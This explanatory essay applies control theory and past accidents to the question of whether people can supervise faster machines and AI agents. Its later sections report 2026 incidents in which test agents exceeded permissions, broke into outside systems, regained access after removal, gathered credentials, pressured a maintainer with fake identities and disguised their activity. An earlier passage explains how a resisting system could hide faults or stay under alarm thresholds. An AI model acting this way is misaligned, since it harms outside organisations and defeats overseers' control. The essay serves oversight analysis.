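Companies usually run thousands of copies of one model. The copies share parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, so they have the same weaknesses and gaps in knowledge. A misleading instruction or rare situation that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too. People who went to the same school and follow the same manual also tend to make similar mistakes, but they differ in experience and temperament, so somebody often notices what the rest have missed.

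Taking a majority vote among several unreliable parts is an old way to make a reliable whole, but it works less well when the parts share weaknesses. Suppose each of three advisers is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, and adding more advisers lowers that figure further. If the advisers always make the same errors, the figure stays at 20 per cent however many there are. Shared errors have a greater effect on the risk of rare disasters. With 950 agents that each have a 1 per cent chance of failure, independent errors would cause nine or ten failures on a typical run, and all the agents would practically never fail together. If the errors were perfectly shared, all 950 agents would fail together in one run out of 100 on average, and none would fail in the other 99.

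Real systems fall somewhere between these cases. Models generate text partly at random, and copies working on different material encounter different problems, so their mistakes do not fully overlap. Engineers can reduce the overlap further by having another company's model check the work, although models trained on similar text may also share blind spots.

Uniformity also helps the people in charge. A tester who finds a fault in one copy has found it in all of them, and a developer can correct every copy with a single update, which no employer can do with a human workforce. This only helps if someone finds the fault before all the copies encounter the conditions that trigger it at the same time.

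## When is a slow controller too slow?

A controller repeatedly senses what a system is doing, decides what to do, acts, and then senses the result. Its response time is how long it takes to notice a problem, decide and act. Whether that is short enough depends on how fast errors grow in the meantime, so the fact that humans think more slowly than machines does not by itself mean they cannot keep control.

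Suppose a fault in a computer network doubles in size every ten minutes, and the people in charge need two hours to notice it, agree on a fix and apply it. In those two hours the fault doubles 12 times and becomes about 4,000 times as large, so the fix comes far too late. If the fault doubled only once a day, it would grow by about 6 per cent in the same two hours, and the fix would come in good time.

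An error that doubles every d minutes grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over a response time of T minutes. The faulty machine's computing speed affects this growth only by shortening the doubling time, as it would if an agent repeated its mistake thousands of times a minute. A processor that runs a billion correct cycles per second needs no correction, but Wiener warned that a bottle factory could ruin its owner over several months.

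The same formula gives the time people have as d × log2(M/m), where M is the largest error they can tolerate and m is the smallest they can notice.

| Doubling time | Growth during a two-hour response | Time available if people notice the fault at a thousandth of the tolerable size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | about 10^36 times | 10 minutes |
| 10 minutes | about 4,000 times | 1 hour 40 minutes |
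| 1 hour | 4 times | 10 hours |
| 1 day | 1.06 times | 10 days |

A real fault eventually stops doubling because there are no more computers to infect or no more money to lose, but the damage may be intolerable long before then. Halving the fault's growth rate doubles the time available to respond, while making the alarm twice as sensitive adds only one doubling time.

### Why a short stick is harder to balance than a long one

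Balancing a stick on a fingertip is the standard laboratory example of control with a delay. *To react or not to react?* (2014), a study of people balancing virtual sticks, uses the growth formula in the form e^(Δ/τ), where Δ is the person's delay and τ is the growth time, the time it takes the tilt to become about 2.7 times as large. A delay that is short compared with the growth time only makes the stick swing a little more widely.

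Beyond a certain delay, a controller cannot balance a stick. *Virtual stick balancing* (Kovacs, Milton and Insperger, 2019) analyses a controller that pushes harder the more the stick tilts and the faster it is tilting, but reacts to the tilt as it was a moment ago. The longest delay at which this controller can balance a stick of length L is √(4L/(3g)), where g is gravitational acceleration (9.8 m/s²). That is 0.37 seconds for a one-metre stick and 0.18 seconds for a 25-centimetre stick. The shorter stick allows less delay because it falls faster, so it tilts further before the correction arrives.

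Solving the formula for length shows that the shortest stick a person with a delay of τ seconds could balance is ¾gτ² long. *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* cites estimates of the delay in fingertip balancing that range from 0.08 to 0.22 seconds, which would make the shortest stick between 5 and 36 centimetres long. If the delay doubles, the shortest stick becomes four times as long. Kovacs and colleagues tested this relation on 27 beginners by adding delays to a stick on a screen, and the shortest length the beginners could balance rose with the square of the delay.

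The longest delay is √2 times the growth time, whatever the length of the stick, so this kind of controller fails once the tilt can grow about fourfold before the correction arrives. In practice it fails at shorter delays. A controller that may misjudge the strength of its response to the tilt by 10 per cent needs a stick more than twice as long.

A cleverer controller could do better, but only up to a point. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, show that any controller in their model, however intelligent, must amplify some of its measurement errors by at least e^(τp), where τ is now the delay and p is the growth rate of the stick's tilt. The worst amplification is at least 2.7 times if the delay equals one growth time (1/p), 20 times if it equals three, and 22,000 times if it equals ten. This supports the argument from speed where errors grow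 quickly, because human wisdom can't make up for a delay of many growth times.

Leong and Doyle also separate speed from strength. A 20-kilogram gym bar is no harder to balance than a light stick, although it is more tiring to hold up. Where the person looks matters more. Watching a point low on the stick makes balancing harder, because that point can seem to stand still while the stick is swinging.

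### How much a controller has to know

Even a controller that reacts instantly needs information about which way to push, and the data-rate theorem gives how much it needs at minimum. If a quantity grows by a factor a at each step when left alone, the controller must receive more than log2(a) bits per step to keep that quantity within bounds.

To see why, suppose the controller knows only that the quantity lies within a certain range. At each step the range stretches by the factor a, and one bit, such as "left half" or "right half", cuts it in two. If a is less than 2, the range shrinks overall and the controller gradually closes in on the quantity. If a is more than 2, the range keeps growing despite the bit, and the controller loses track of the quantity.

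Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that one bit per step is enough for any a below 2, even if random shocks sometimes throw the quantity far off. In their scheme, the bit usually indicates whether the quantity is too high or too low. At set intervals, it instead indicates whether the quantity is still inside the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting and searches larger and larger ranges until it finds the quantity again.

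These requirements are small by human standards. Controlling a quantity that doubles every ten minutes takes slightly more than one bit of information every ten minutes. A person who consciously takes in 10 bits per second receives 6,000 bits in that time, enough in principle to follow thousands of such quantities. The amount an AI agent writes doesn't change this calculation, so a supervisor doesn't fail merely because the agent writes faster than anyone can read.

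The difficulty is getting the right bit. Kostina and colleagues assume that something observes the quantity correctly and passes on the most useful fact about it. In *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider the earlier stage, where sensors may be noisy or distorted, and prove that the measurements themselves must carry information at least as fast as the system's errors expand. If they carry less, no later analysis can make up for it. A supervisor who receives 34,000 words a minute may still lack the necessary information if none of the words concern the quantity that is going wrong.

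In the theorem, "within bounds" means only that the quantity does not grow without limit. The bounds can be so wide that a system proven stable is still dangerous. Kostina and colleagues show that a constant delay doesn't raise the number of bits needed, but a delay of ℓ steps multiplies the remaining error by a^ℓ, where a is the factor by which the quantity grows at each step. If the quantity grows by half at each step, a delay of ten steps makes the error about 58 times as large.

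Real systems usually have many changing quantities. The controller needs the sum of the bits required for each quantity that grows, and can ignore those that die away without help. This rule holds for linear systems, in which doubling a disturbance doubles its effect. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that in nonlinear systems, holding a quantity at one point, keeping it inside a region and bringing it back from anywhere are fundamentally different problems. Companies and AI agents are nonlinear, so the theorem is a guide to what a supervisor should watch but can't be expected to give the number of supervisors needed.

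### Enough different responses

A controller may learn of a problem in time and still have no suitable response. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, formulated this in 1956 as the law of requisite variety, under which a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances calling for different ones. If D disturbances each call for a different response and the controller has only R responses, at least D/R different outcomes will remain. With 12 kinds of fault and three remedies, there will be at least four outcomes, so the controller can't always produce the intended one.

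The law counts only disturbances that call for different responses, so a supervisor may not need a separate response for everything a capable AI agent can do. Switching a machine off is a single response that deals with many different faults, provided the machine can stop safely. A pilot can't safely switch off the engines in flight, and so needs a separate procedure for each kind of failure. The number of responses people need therefore depends greatly on whether they can safely stop the system.

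Chin and colleagues extend Ashby's law to time. A thermostat that measures the temperature once a year will not keep a room warm, however powerful the heater. They also mention the Swiss air force, which in 2014 flew only during business hours and had to rely on its French and Italian neighbours for incidents outside those hours. High volume can have the same effect as bad timing. An office that easily answers one request for information may miss every deadline if a thousand arrive together.

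Chin and colleagues distinguish between what a controller could do and what it will do. A heater that could cope with a blizzard may fail in one because its owner has set it never to run at full power. Similarly, if a company has a working stop button but its staff are afraid to press it, the button doesn't count as a means of control under Ashby's law.

Ashby and Roger Conant later added that a good controller must have a model of whatever it controls. The model needs to include only the features that matter for control, so people can sometimes control things more complicated than themselves. A driver, for example, needs to know how a car responds to the brake, but not what happens inside the engine. With a new kind of AI system, however, people may not know beforehand which features matter.

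### Four conditions, at several levels

Chin and colleagues combine these ideas into four conditions for being in control:

- people can set goals that they have a reasonable chance of reaching, and change them when circumstances change;
- the loop of sensing, deciding and acting works;
- the system they use has enough capacity, or requisite variety, to deal with whatever gets in its way;
- the goals of its parts agree well enough with the goals of the whole.

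A gap in speed mainly threatens the loop and the capacity to respond. Goals can be foolish or in conflict at any speed.

Chin and colleagues apply the conditions separately at each level of an organisation. A delivery company doesn't control how its drivers turn the wheel. If one driver skids off the road, the driver loses control of the truck, but the company can send another and still deliver the goods. If an earthquake stops most of the trucks at once, the company loses control of its deliveries too. The *Titanic* was built to survive the flooding of four watertight compartments, and the iceberg opened five. Even then, enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation would probably have achieved the higher-level goal of getting the passengers to New York alive.

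A person who can't follow an AI agent's individual steps may still control the result, if failures stay small and somebody can replace what has failed. But the replacement has to come before the harm grows too large. If a delivery truck breaks down, sending another one a day later is soon enough for furniture but too late for transplant organs.

The framework is better at finding weak points than at measuring how much control someone has. What counts as a "reliable" result depends on the context, and a single failure can fit several of the framework's conditions. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, for instance, was a failure of capacity, because a rubber seal did not work properly in the cold, and also a conflict of goals, because NASA wanted to launch often as well as safely.

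### How slow controllers govern fast processes

The surest way to control a fast process is to build it so that errors shrink on their own. A stick that hangs from the hand returns to rest by itself. Leong and Doyle call stabilising it trivial, though the stick and the gravity are the same as when it is balanced upright. A company can design its software similarly, for instance by making an agent's permissions expire every hour unless someone renews them, so that the agent gradually loses the ability to do harm if nobody is watching.

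Where errors would still grow while people respond, they can take their time setting limits before the agent starts. An agent that may spend at most £1,000 an hour can lose at most £2,000 in the two hours people take to respond, however fast it thinks. Without the limit, the loss might double every few minutes.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply a method from safety-critical industries that treats control in this way. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them, then derive constraints that keep the system out of those states. On this view, a system is under control while it stays within its constraints. They stress that a system can become dangerous because of the way its parts interact, even if every AI component works exactly as its developers trained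 it to. Limiting each part is therefore not enough, since a thousand agents with a limit of £1,000 an hour each can together lose £1 million an hour.

An automatic cut-out goes further and stops the process when a measurement crosses a threshold. Even a simple household fuse breaks the circuit long before the householder smells smoke, and stock exchanges halt trading on the same principle. The cut-out acts faster than people can, but people choose the threshold beforehand and decide afterwards whether to restart. A cut-out is of little use if stopping is itself dangerous, or if nobody thought to measure the kind of damage that occurs.

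People can also gain time by making actions reversible. If a bank holds large transfers for a day before they become final, its staff have a day to find a fraud that took a tenth of a second to commit. Some actions, such as publishing a secret, cannot be reversed, and if people have already acted on a mistaken transfer, reversing it may not undo everything that followed.

A slow controller can set the goal and leave the fast corrections to a machine. The owner of a house sets the thermostat to 20 degrees and may not touch it for months, while it switches the heating on and off thousands of times. The owner only has to be fast enough to correct the errors that the thermostat doesn't. Chin and colleagues describe companies directing their drivers in much the same way, through rules and bonuses.

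This method depends on their fourth condition and goes wrong when the fast part pursues something slightly different from the goal. In one of their examples, a company offers a driver a bonus for delivering all the day's parcels, but counts a parcel as delivered once the driver scans it at the customer's address. The driver can scan every parcel and keep it. A fast machine can exploit a badly chosen target many more times before anyone looks. The company could give its drivers less freedom, but they would be less able to cope with a closed road or a customer who has moved.

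Engineers normally use several of these methods together. A factory robot may have a fixed maximum speed, a light barrier that stops it when someone comes near, and a manager who decides each morning what it should make. The manager takes hours to respond, which does no harm because the speed limit and the light barrier handle the dangers that develop in milliseconds.

### When the system resists

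These results treat the controlled system as something that drifts, shakes or breaks, not as something that might wait until its controller looks away. Kostina and colleagues assume that shocks arrive by chance, and so does *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018), which shows that a finite number of bits per step can be enough even for a system whose growth is unpredictable. Chin and colleagues leave strategic opponents to later work. Barrett and colleagues set aside alignment and consider it an open question whether their method would apply to superintelligence.

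The results showing that control is impossible also apply to an opponent, because an opponent could do at least as much damage as chance. The results showing that control is possible must be rechecked, because an opponent can change the numbers they depend on. It can choose the kind of damage that grows fastest, hide it until it is large, and slow people down with false alarms. In the earlier example, people who notice a fault that doubles every ten minutes when it is a thousandth of the tolerable size have an hour and 40 minutes to stop it before it exceeds that size. If the opponent hides the fault until it reaches half the tolerable size, they have ten minutes.

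A system that writes the reports on its own behaviour can also conceal the facts its supervisors need. Li and colleagues proved that once the measurements carry too little information about the growing error, no controller can succeed, however fast or intelligent. Supervisors therefore need some measurements that the system can't alter, such as a bank's own record of an agent's spending.

Ashby described regulation as a game in which one player makes a disturbance and the other, the controller, chooses a response. The rules favour the controller because it sees the disturbance before choosing. A real opponent would try to hide its move or wait until the controller had committed itself. It might also find a move that the controller had never listed as possible.

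An opponent that can predict its controller gains even more. Chin and colleagues give the example of a guard who passes a door every three minutes, which leaves an intruder two and a half minutes to break in. If the guard instead passes at random times, still once every three minutes on average, a break-in of that length will be interrupted more than half the time. A slow overseer can likewise reduce an agent's advantage by checking its work at times the agent cannot predict.

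One result in the paper by Kostina and colleagues holds even against an opponent who chooses the disturbances. Suppose that no disturbance can be larger than B, and that the quantity grows by a factor a of less than 2 at each step. If the quantity starts close enough to its target, one bit per step then keeps it within B/(1 − a/2) of the target. With a at 1.5, that is four times B. The proof uses only the size of the disturbances, so the opponent can choose every one of them and know the controller's whole method. But the bit must be true, and the correction must take effect. If the disturbances have no maximum size, the method works only because large ones are rare, and an opponent could produce a large one at any time.

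A limit set in advance can supply that maximum, provided that the system can't change it. An instruction to an agent not to spend more than £1,000 an hour works only as long as the agent follows it, whereas a bank that refuses any further payment enforces the limit whatever the agent does. An alarm threshold is weaker than an enforced limit, because a system that knows the threshold can stay just below it indefinitely. Under the bank's limit, an agent that spends £999 every hour still does no more damage than its owners have already decided they can bear.

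The other methods also depend on what the system can reach. It may destroy the backups first, or choose the one action that nobody can reverse. Leaving the details to the system offers little protection if it resists its controller, because it then already fails the fourth condition. We can use control theory to work out how much a firm external limit helps, but not whether the agent could talk the bank's staff into raising it.

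## What has happened where machines already act faster than their supervisors?

Share traders, air-defence crews and fighter pilots supervised machines faster than themselves long before AI agents existed, and official inquiries have timed some of the resulting accidents to the second. In 2026, organisations that test AI agents reported more cases. People had a minute or less to respond in some of these accidents, but in others they had weeks and still responded late.

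### The flash crash and the five-second pause

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 5 per cent in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the fall to one large sale of E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2.32 pm an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace at 9 per cent of the contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

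High-frequency trading firms, whose computers often hold a position for only seconds, bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though few other buyers had arrived. In one 14-second period, the firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

At 28 seconds past 2.45, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers came back and the price began to rise, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The pause ended the fall even though the fund's program, which had originally caused it, went on selling until 2.51. It interrupted the feedback between trading programs for long enough to let buyers return. Nobody had to diagnose the problem first,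 which would have been impossible in five seconds.

The pause covered only the futures. Individual shares had no such safeguard, and many trading firms had switched off their systems or stopped offering realistic prices. Some shares changed hands for a cent and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about three o'clock. People fixed the remaining damage at their own speed, with the exchanges cancelling more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier level.

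### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the stockbroker Knight Capital had no comparable brake. A technician had installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders to market, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The eighth still held a disused program that could no longer recognise when it had filled an order. After the market opened at 9.30, it received 212 customer orders and kept buying and selling after it had filled them. In about 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 per second, and it eventually lost over $460 million.

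Knight's staff could have learned of the fault before it did any damage. From 8.01 that morning an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the error, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and its staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. They couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected trades from several sources and the monitoring tool fell behind in heavy trading. Technicians then removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began to make the same error.

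The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight accumulated about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it bought and shares it sold without owning them. If these positions had built up evenly, the account would have passed its limit in about one second. At that rate, an alert supervisor who took a minute to stop the system would have let through about $150 million, whereas an enforced limit would have kept the consequences minor.

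### How market-wide limits have performed

Regulators had already begun to extend automatic pauses to shares. In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any stock whose price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. In 2013 exchanges began replacing this rule with Limit Up–Limit Down, which keeps trades within a band around each stock's recent average price and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. A separate rule halts the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, does so again at 13 per cent, and ends trading for the day at 20 per cent.

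The whole-market brake halted trading four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, and trading resumed smoothly each time. Prices kept falling, though, and the index ended 16 March down 12 per cent. Investors had real reasons to sell that month, which a pause could not remove. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* describes a related concern that an advisory committee raised after the flash crash. The committee's members thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke.

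The single-stock limits had their worst day on 24 August 2015, when they paused trading 1,278 times in 471 securities. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, whose prices normally follow the shares the funds own. With so many shares and funds halted, traders could not work out what the funds were worth, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. In June 2024 a software fault in the system that publishes the price bands caused the limits to fail. Shares in Berkshire Hathaway, worth over $600,000 each, traded at about $185 until the New York Stock Exchange halted them and later cancelled the trades.

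The limits have nevertheless done what regulators introduced them to do. No later disturbance has caused chaos across the whole US share market as in 2010, although trading is no slower. But price limits protect markets rather than individual firms, and they would not have prevented most of Knight's trades, which moved many stocks by less than 10 per cent.

### Patriot missiles and fighter jets

In the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can launch missiles automatically or on its crew's order. On 23 March, one battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew fired.

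The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). They had trained mainly to recognise general types of threat and had little practice in spotting false alarms. Some of the equipment they could have used to check with other units had not arrived, and the Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But they thought a missile was heading for their own radar, so waiting did not seem safe.

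Commanders reacted by having crews keep their launchers on standby, as Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, recounts in *Army of None* (2018). On 2 April another battery's screen showed what looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution, intending to leave the decision to fire open. The system was still set to fire automatically, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. It hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

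The *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Patriot System Performance* (2005), a US inquiry, found that the Patriot missile system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, so the radars had millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. Even very rare errors would sooner or later kill someone. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

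Fighter pilots have had a better experience with a machine that reacts faster than they do. Since 2014, US F-16s have carried an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the pilot has not pulled up by about a second and a half before escape becomes impossible, the system rolls the aircraft upright and climbs. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the system pulled the jet out of a supersonic dive. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving at least a dozen pilots.

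Its designers put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second and preventing collisions third. The pilot can override the system, which rarely interferes with intended manoeuvres because it waits until the last moment to act. Its task is also easier than Patriot's, because mountains are mapped and don't move. A false alarm causes an unwanted climb, whereas one in an air-defence battery can kill the crew of a friendly aircraft.

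### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the US military used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That averages about one target every 86 seconds. Many teams worked in parallel, so we can't infer from this average how long anyone spent on a particular target.

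One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

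These explanations can all be partly true. If a database still listed the school as a military building, a slow human process could have made the same mistake. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after American intelligence officers got the location of their intended target wrong, using old maps and databases that did not show the embassy's new site. The argument against fast targeting is that it leaves less time to notice such errors and produces many more targets on which to make them. To decide whether speed contributed to the error at Minab, investigators would need to establish who reviewed the target, for how long and with what information. The strike shows how much harm a targeting error can do, but it is weak evidence about machine speed until they publish an answer.

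### AI agents that left their tests

The 2026 incidents with AI agents unfolded much more slowly than the flash crash. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a message for other agents, which it had no permission to contact. On 26 May an agent reached the internet, also without permission.

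An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who later handled the problem did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July engineers rebuilt the service the agents had misused. Agents regained internet access through it on 8 July, the day OpenAI lists the rebuild as complete, and attacked Hugging Face over the following days. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face a day later and disclosed its responsibility on 21 July.

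*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, most of which failed. That is about five per minute, which a small team could have watched. Almost eight weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the alert that OpenAI finally acted on, so its response was slow mainly because people did not understand the early signs.

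Better monitoring might have helped. OpenAI now uses AI monitors to read the reasoning its models write down as they work. It estimates that the current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors with knowledge of what had happened. An alert also helps only if it leads to action, and the one on 27 June did not. Under a new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At the average pace of the July attack, agents would take about 150 more actions in that time. OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually trigger a shutdown automatically.

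Hugging Face noticed the intrusion in the week the attack ended, before OpenAI did. It had its own AI monitoring and used AI agents to analyse the attack in hours rather than the days people would usually need, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The defenders first tried models that Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies as Anthropic's. The models' safeguards blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The defenders then switched to an open Chinese model that they could run themselves. Fast defensive tools are therefore useful only if defenders have arranged in advance for permission to use them.

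OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April, and Anthropic found them on 24 July. The two organisations it reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration meant that they did. The models therefore treated real systems as part of the exercise, at least at first. The oldest model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped.

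The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a higher rate in a much smaller sample. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs comparing seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. In some runs, it had also misdescribed the task, making it seem impossible to solve by permitted means. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how often agents take such actions in ordinary use.

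The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. After a general security alert drew attention to it, staff began reviewing the agents' work within minutes and ended every run within an hour. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer, who had no connection to AISI's test, rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm but admits that several attempts came close to succeeding and were stopped by human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

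More incidents followed. Axios reported that by late September OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, and that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for a second time (cited in Parekh, 2026).

### Why some damage was easier to contain

The machines' speed does not explain which of these accidents people could contain. The futures market was among the fastest systems but recovered after five seconds, while OpenAI's agents were slower and caused damage for weeks.

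| Case | Time until something stopped it | What stopped it | What nobody reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures in the flash crash | 13 minutes from the start of the sale | Automatic pause | Losses on trades that stood |
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | Staff | A loss of over $460 million |
| Patriot and the Tornado | The crew had about a minute, and nothing stopped it | Nothing | Two deaths |
| OpenAI's agents | About ten weeks from the first unauthorised message | Staff, after an alert | The copying of private code and data |
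| AISI's agents | Three days | Staff, after an alert | No lasting harm found |

What happens while people are still unsure is a better predictor. At Knight, the orders continued while technicians looked for the cause, and the SEC criticised the firm for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. OpenAI's test continued in June because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. The futures exchange stopped trading first and left the explanation for later, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule now requires. If the pilot does nothing, an F-16 about to hit the ground climbs, whereas a Patriot set to fire automatically launches at an apparent missile unless the crew intervenes.

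Stopping first is easy to recommend for a trading program or a test, because losing a few hours does little harm. But a missile defence that stops whenever its crew has doubts may let a real missile through. Changing the default doesn't remove the danger, so its supervisors need better information, such as a second radar's view or reliable contact with other units, before they have only a minute to decide.

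Reversing the damage depends on people as well as technology. After the flash crash, exchanges had a record of every trade and the authority to cancel it. They could have cancelled Knight's trades too, but regulators let most of them stand because the firms on the other side had made them in good faith. Knight needed emergency investment to survive and merged with a competitor the next year. Hugging Face replaced its credentials and rebuilt the affected servers, but nobody can make a person or a machine return every copy of a file.

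Outsiders limited the damage in several of the agent cases. A volunteer rejected the code from AISI's test. One of Anthropic's models published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, and the website hosting it removed it automatically after about an hour. Neither defence depended on knowing about the test or the model behind it. But the companies running the agents don't control these defences and can't count on every target being as careful.

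### How far systems without goals can stand in for systems with them

Knight's server kept trading and the Patriot software shot down a Tornado, but neither was working against its operators. These accidents are therefore evidence about machines that act faster than people, and they provide little direct evidence about machines that oppose people. As with the results from control theory, the failures are better evidence about an opposing machine than the successes are. For example, Knight's staff needed 45 minutes to stop the server even though it concealed nothing from them.

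The successes depended on things the machines could not change. A five-second pause halts every trading program because none of them can access the exchange's controls, and the terrain below an F-16 doesn't change in response to the aircraft.

The agents of 2026 come closer to being opponents, although they were trying to finish tasks that people had set, and Anthropic saw no sign in its cases of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Of the test tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed with one another, 93 per cent came from a group of 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. OpenAI's agents still regained access after engineers had removed it, and at one point they could read credentials for the company's security monitoring. When someone publicly challenged the code from AISI's test, the agent in that test edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A supervisor has to deal with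 such behaviour whether it comes from hostility or persistence at an assigned task.

This partly answers Samuel's question about where a machine's opposing purpose would come from. The original purpose came from people, and training then made some harmful ways of pursuing it more likely. OpenAI found that during one training run its agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. Some agents later stopped working on their own task and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This resembles the resource gathering expected under instrumental convergence. But other agents refused to take part, and those that carried on often got in one another's way.

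The agents were also easier to stop than a determined opponent would have been. Forlini quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that the agent ran every destructive cloud command only as a simulation. None of the three organisations describes an agent trying to prevent people from ending its run. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were able to stop their tests once they decided to. An AI system that wanted to keep running would have had reason to interfere with that decision, and we can't tell from these incidents how well people would have managed if it had.

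## Can people review the work of agents that produce more than anyone can read?

Long before there were AI agents, psychologists studied people whose job was to watch a machine. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who worked on the control of industrial plants, pointed out in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. The operator has to watch for faults and take over when one occurs, and automation makes both jobs harder.

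Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happened. Operators also lose the skill they need to take over when the machine does the routine work. The first automated plants benefited from operators who had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have that experience. If a company bought a computer because it weighs more facts, faster, than people can, a person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

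### More output than working hours

Bainbridge's operators often had too little to look at, while people who supervise AI agents have too much. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. They also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words per minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results by department:

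| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
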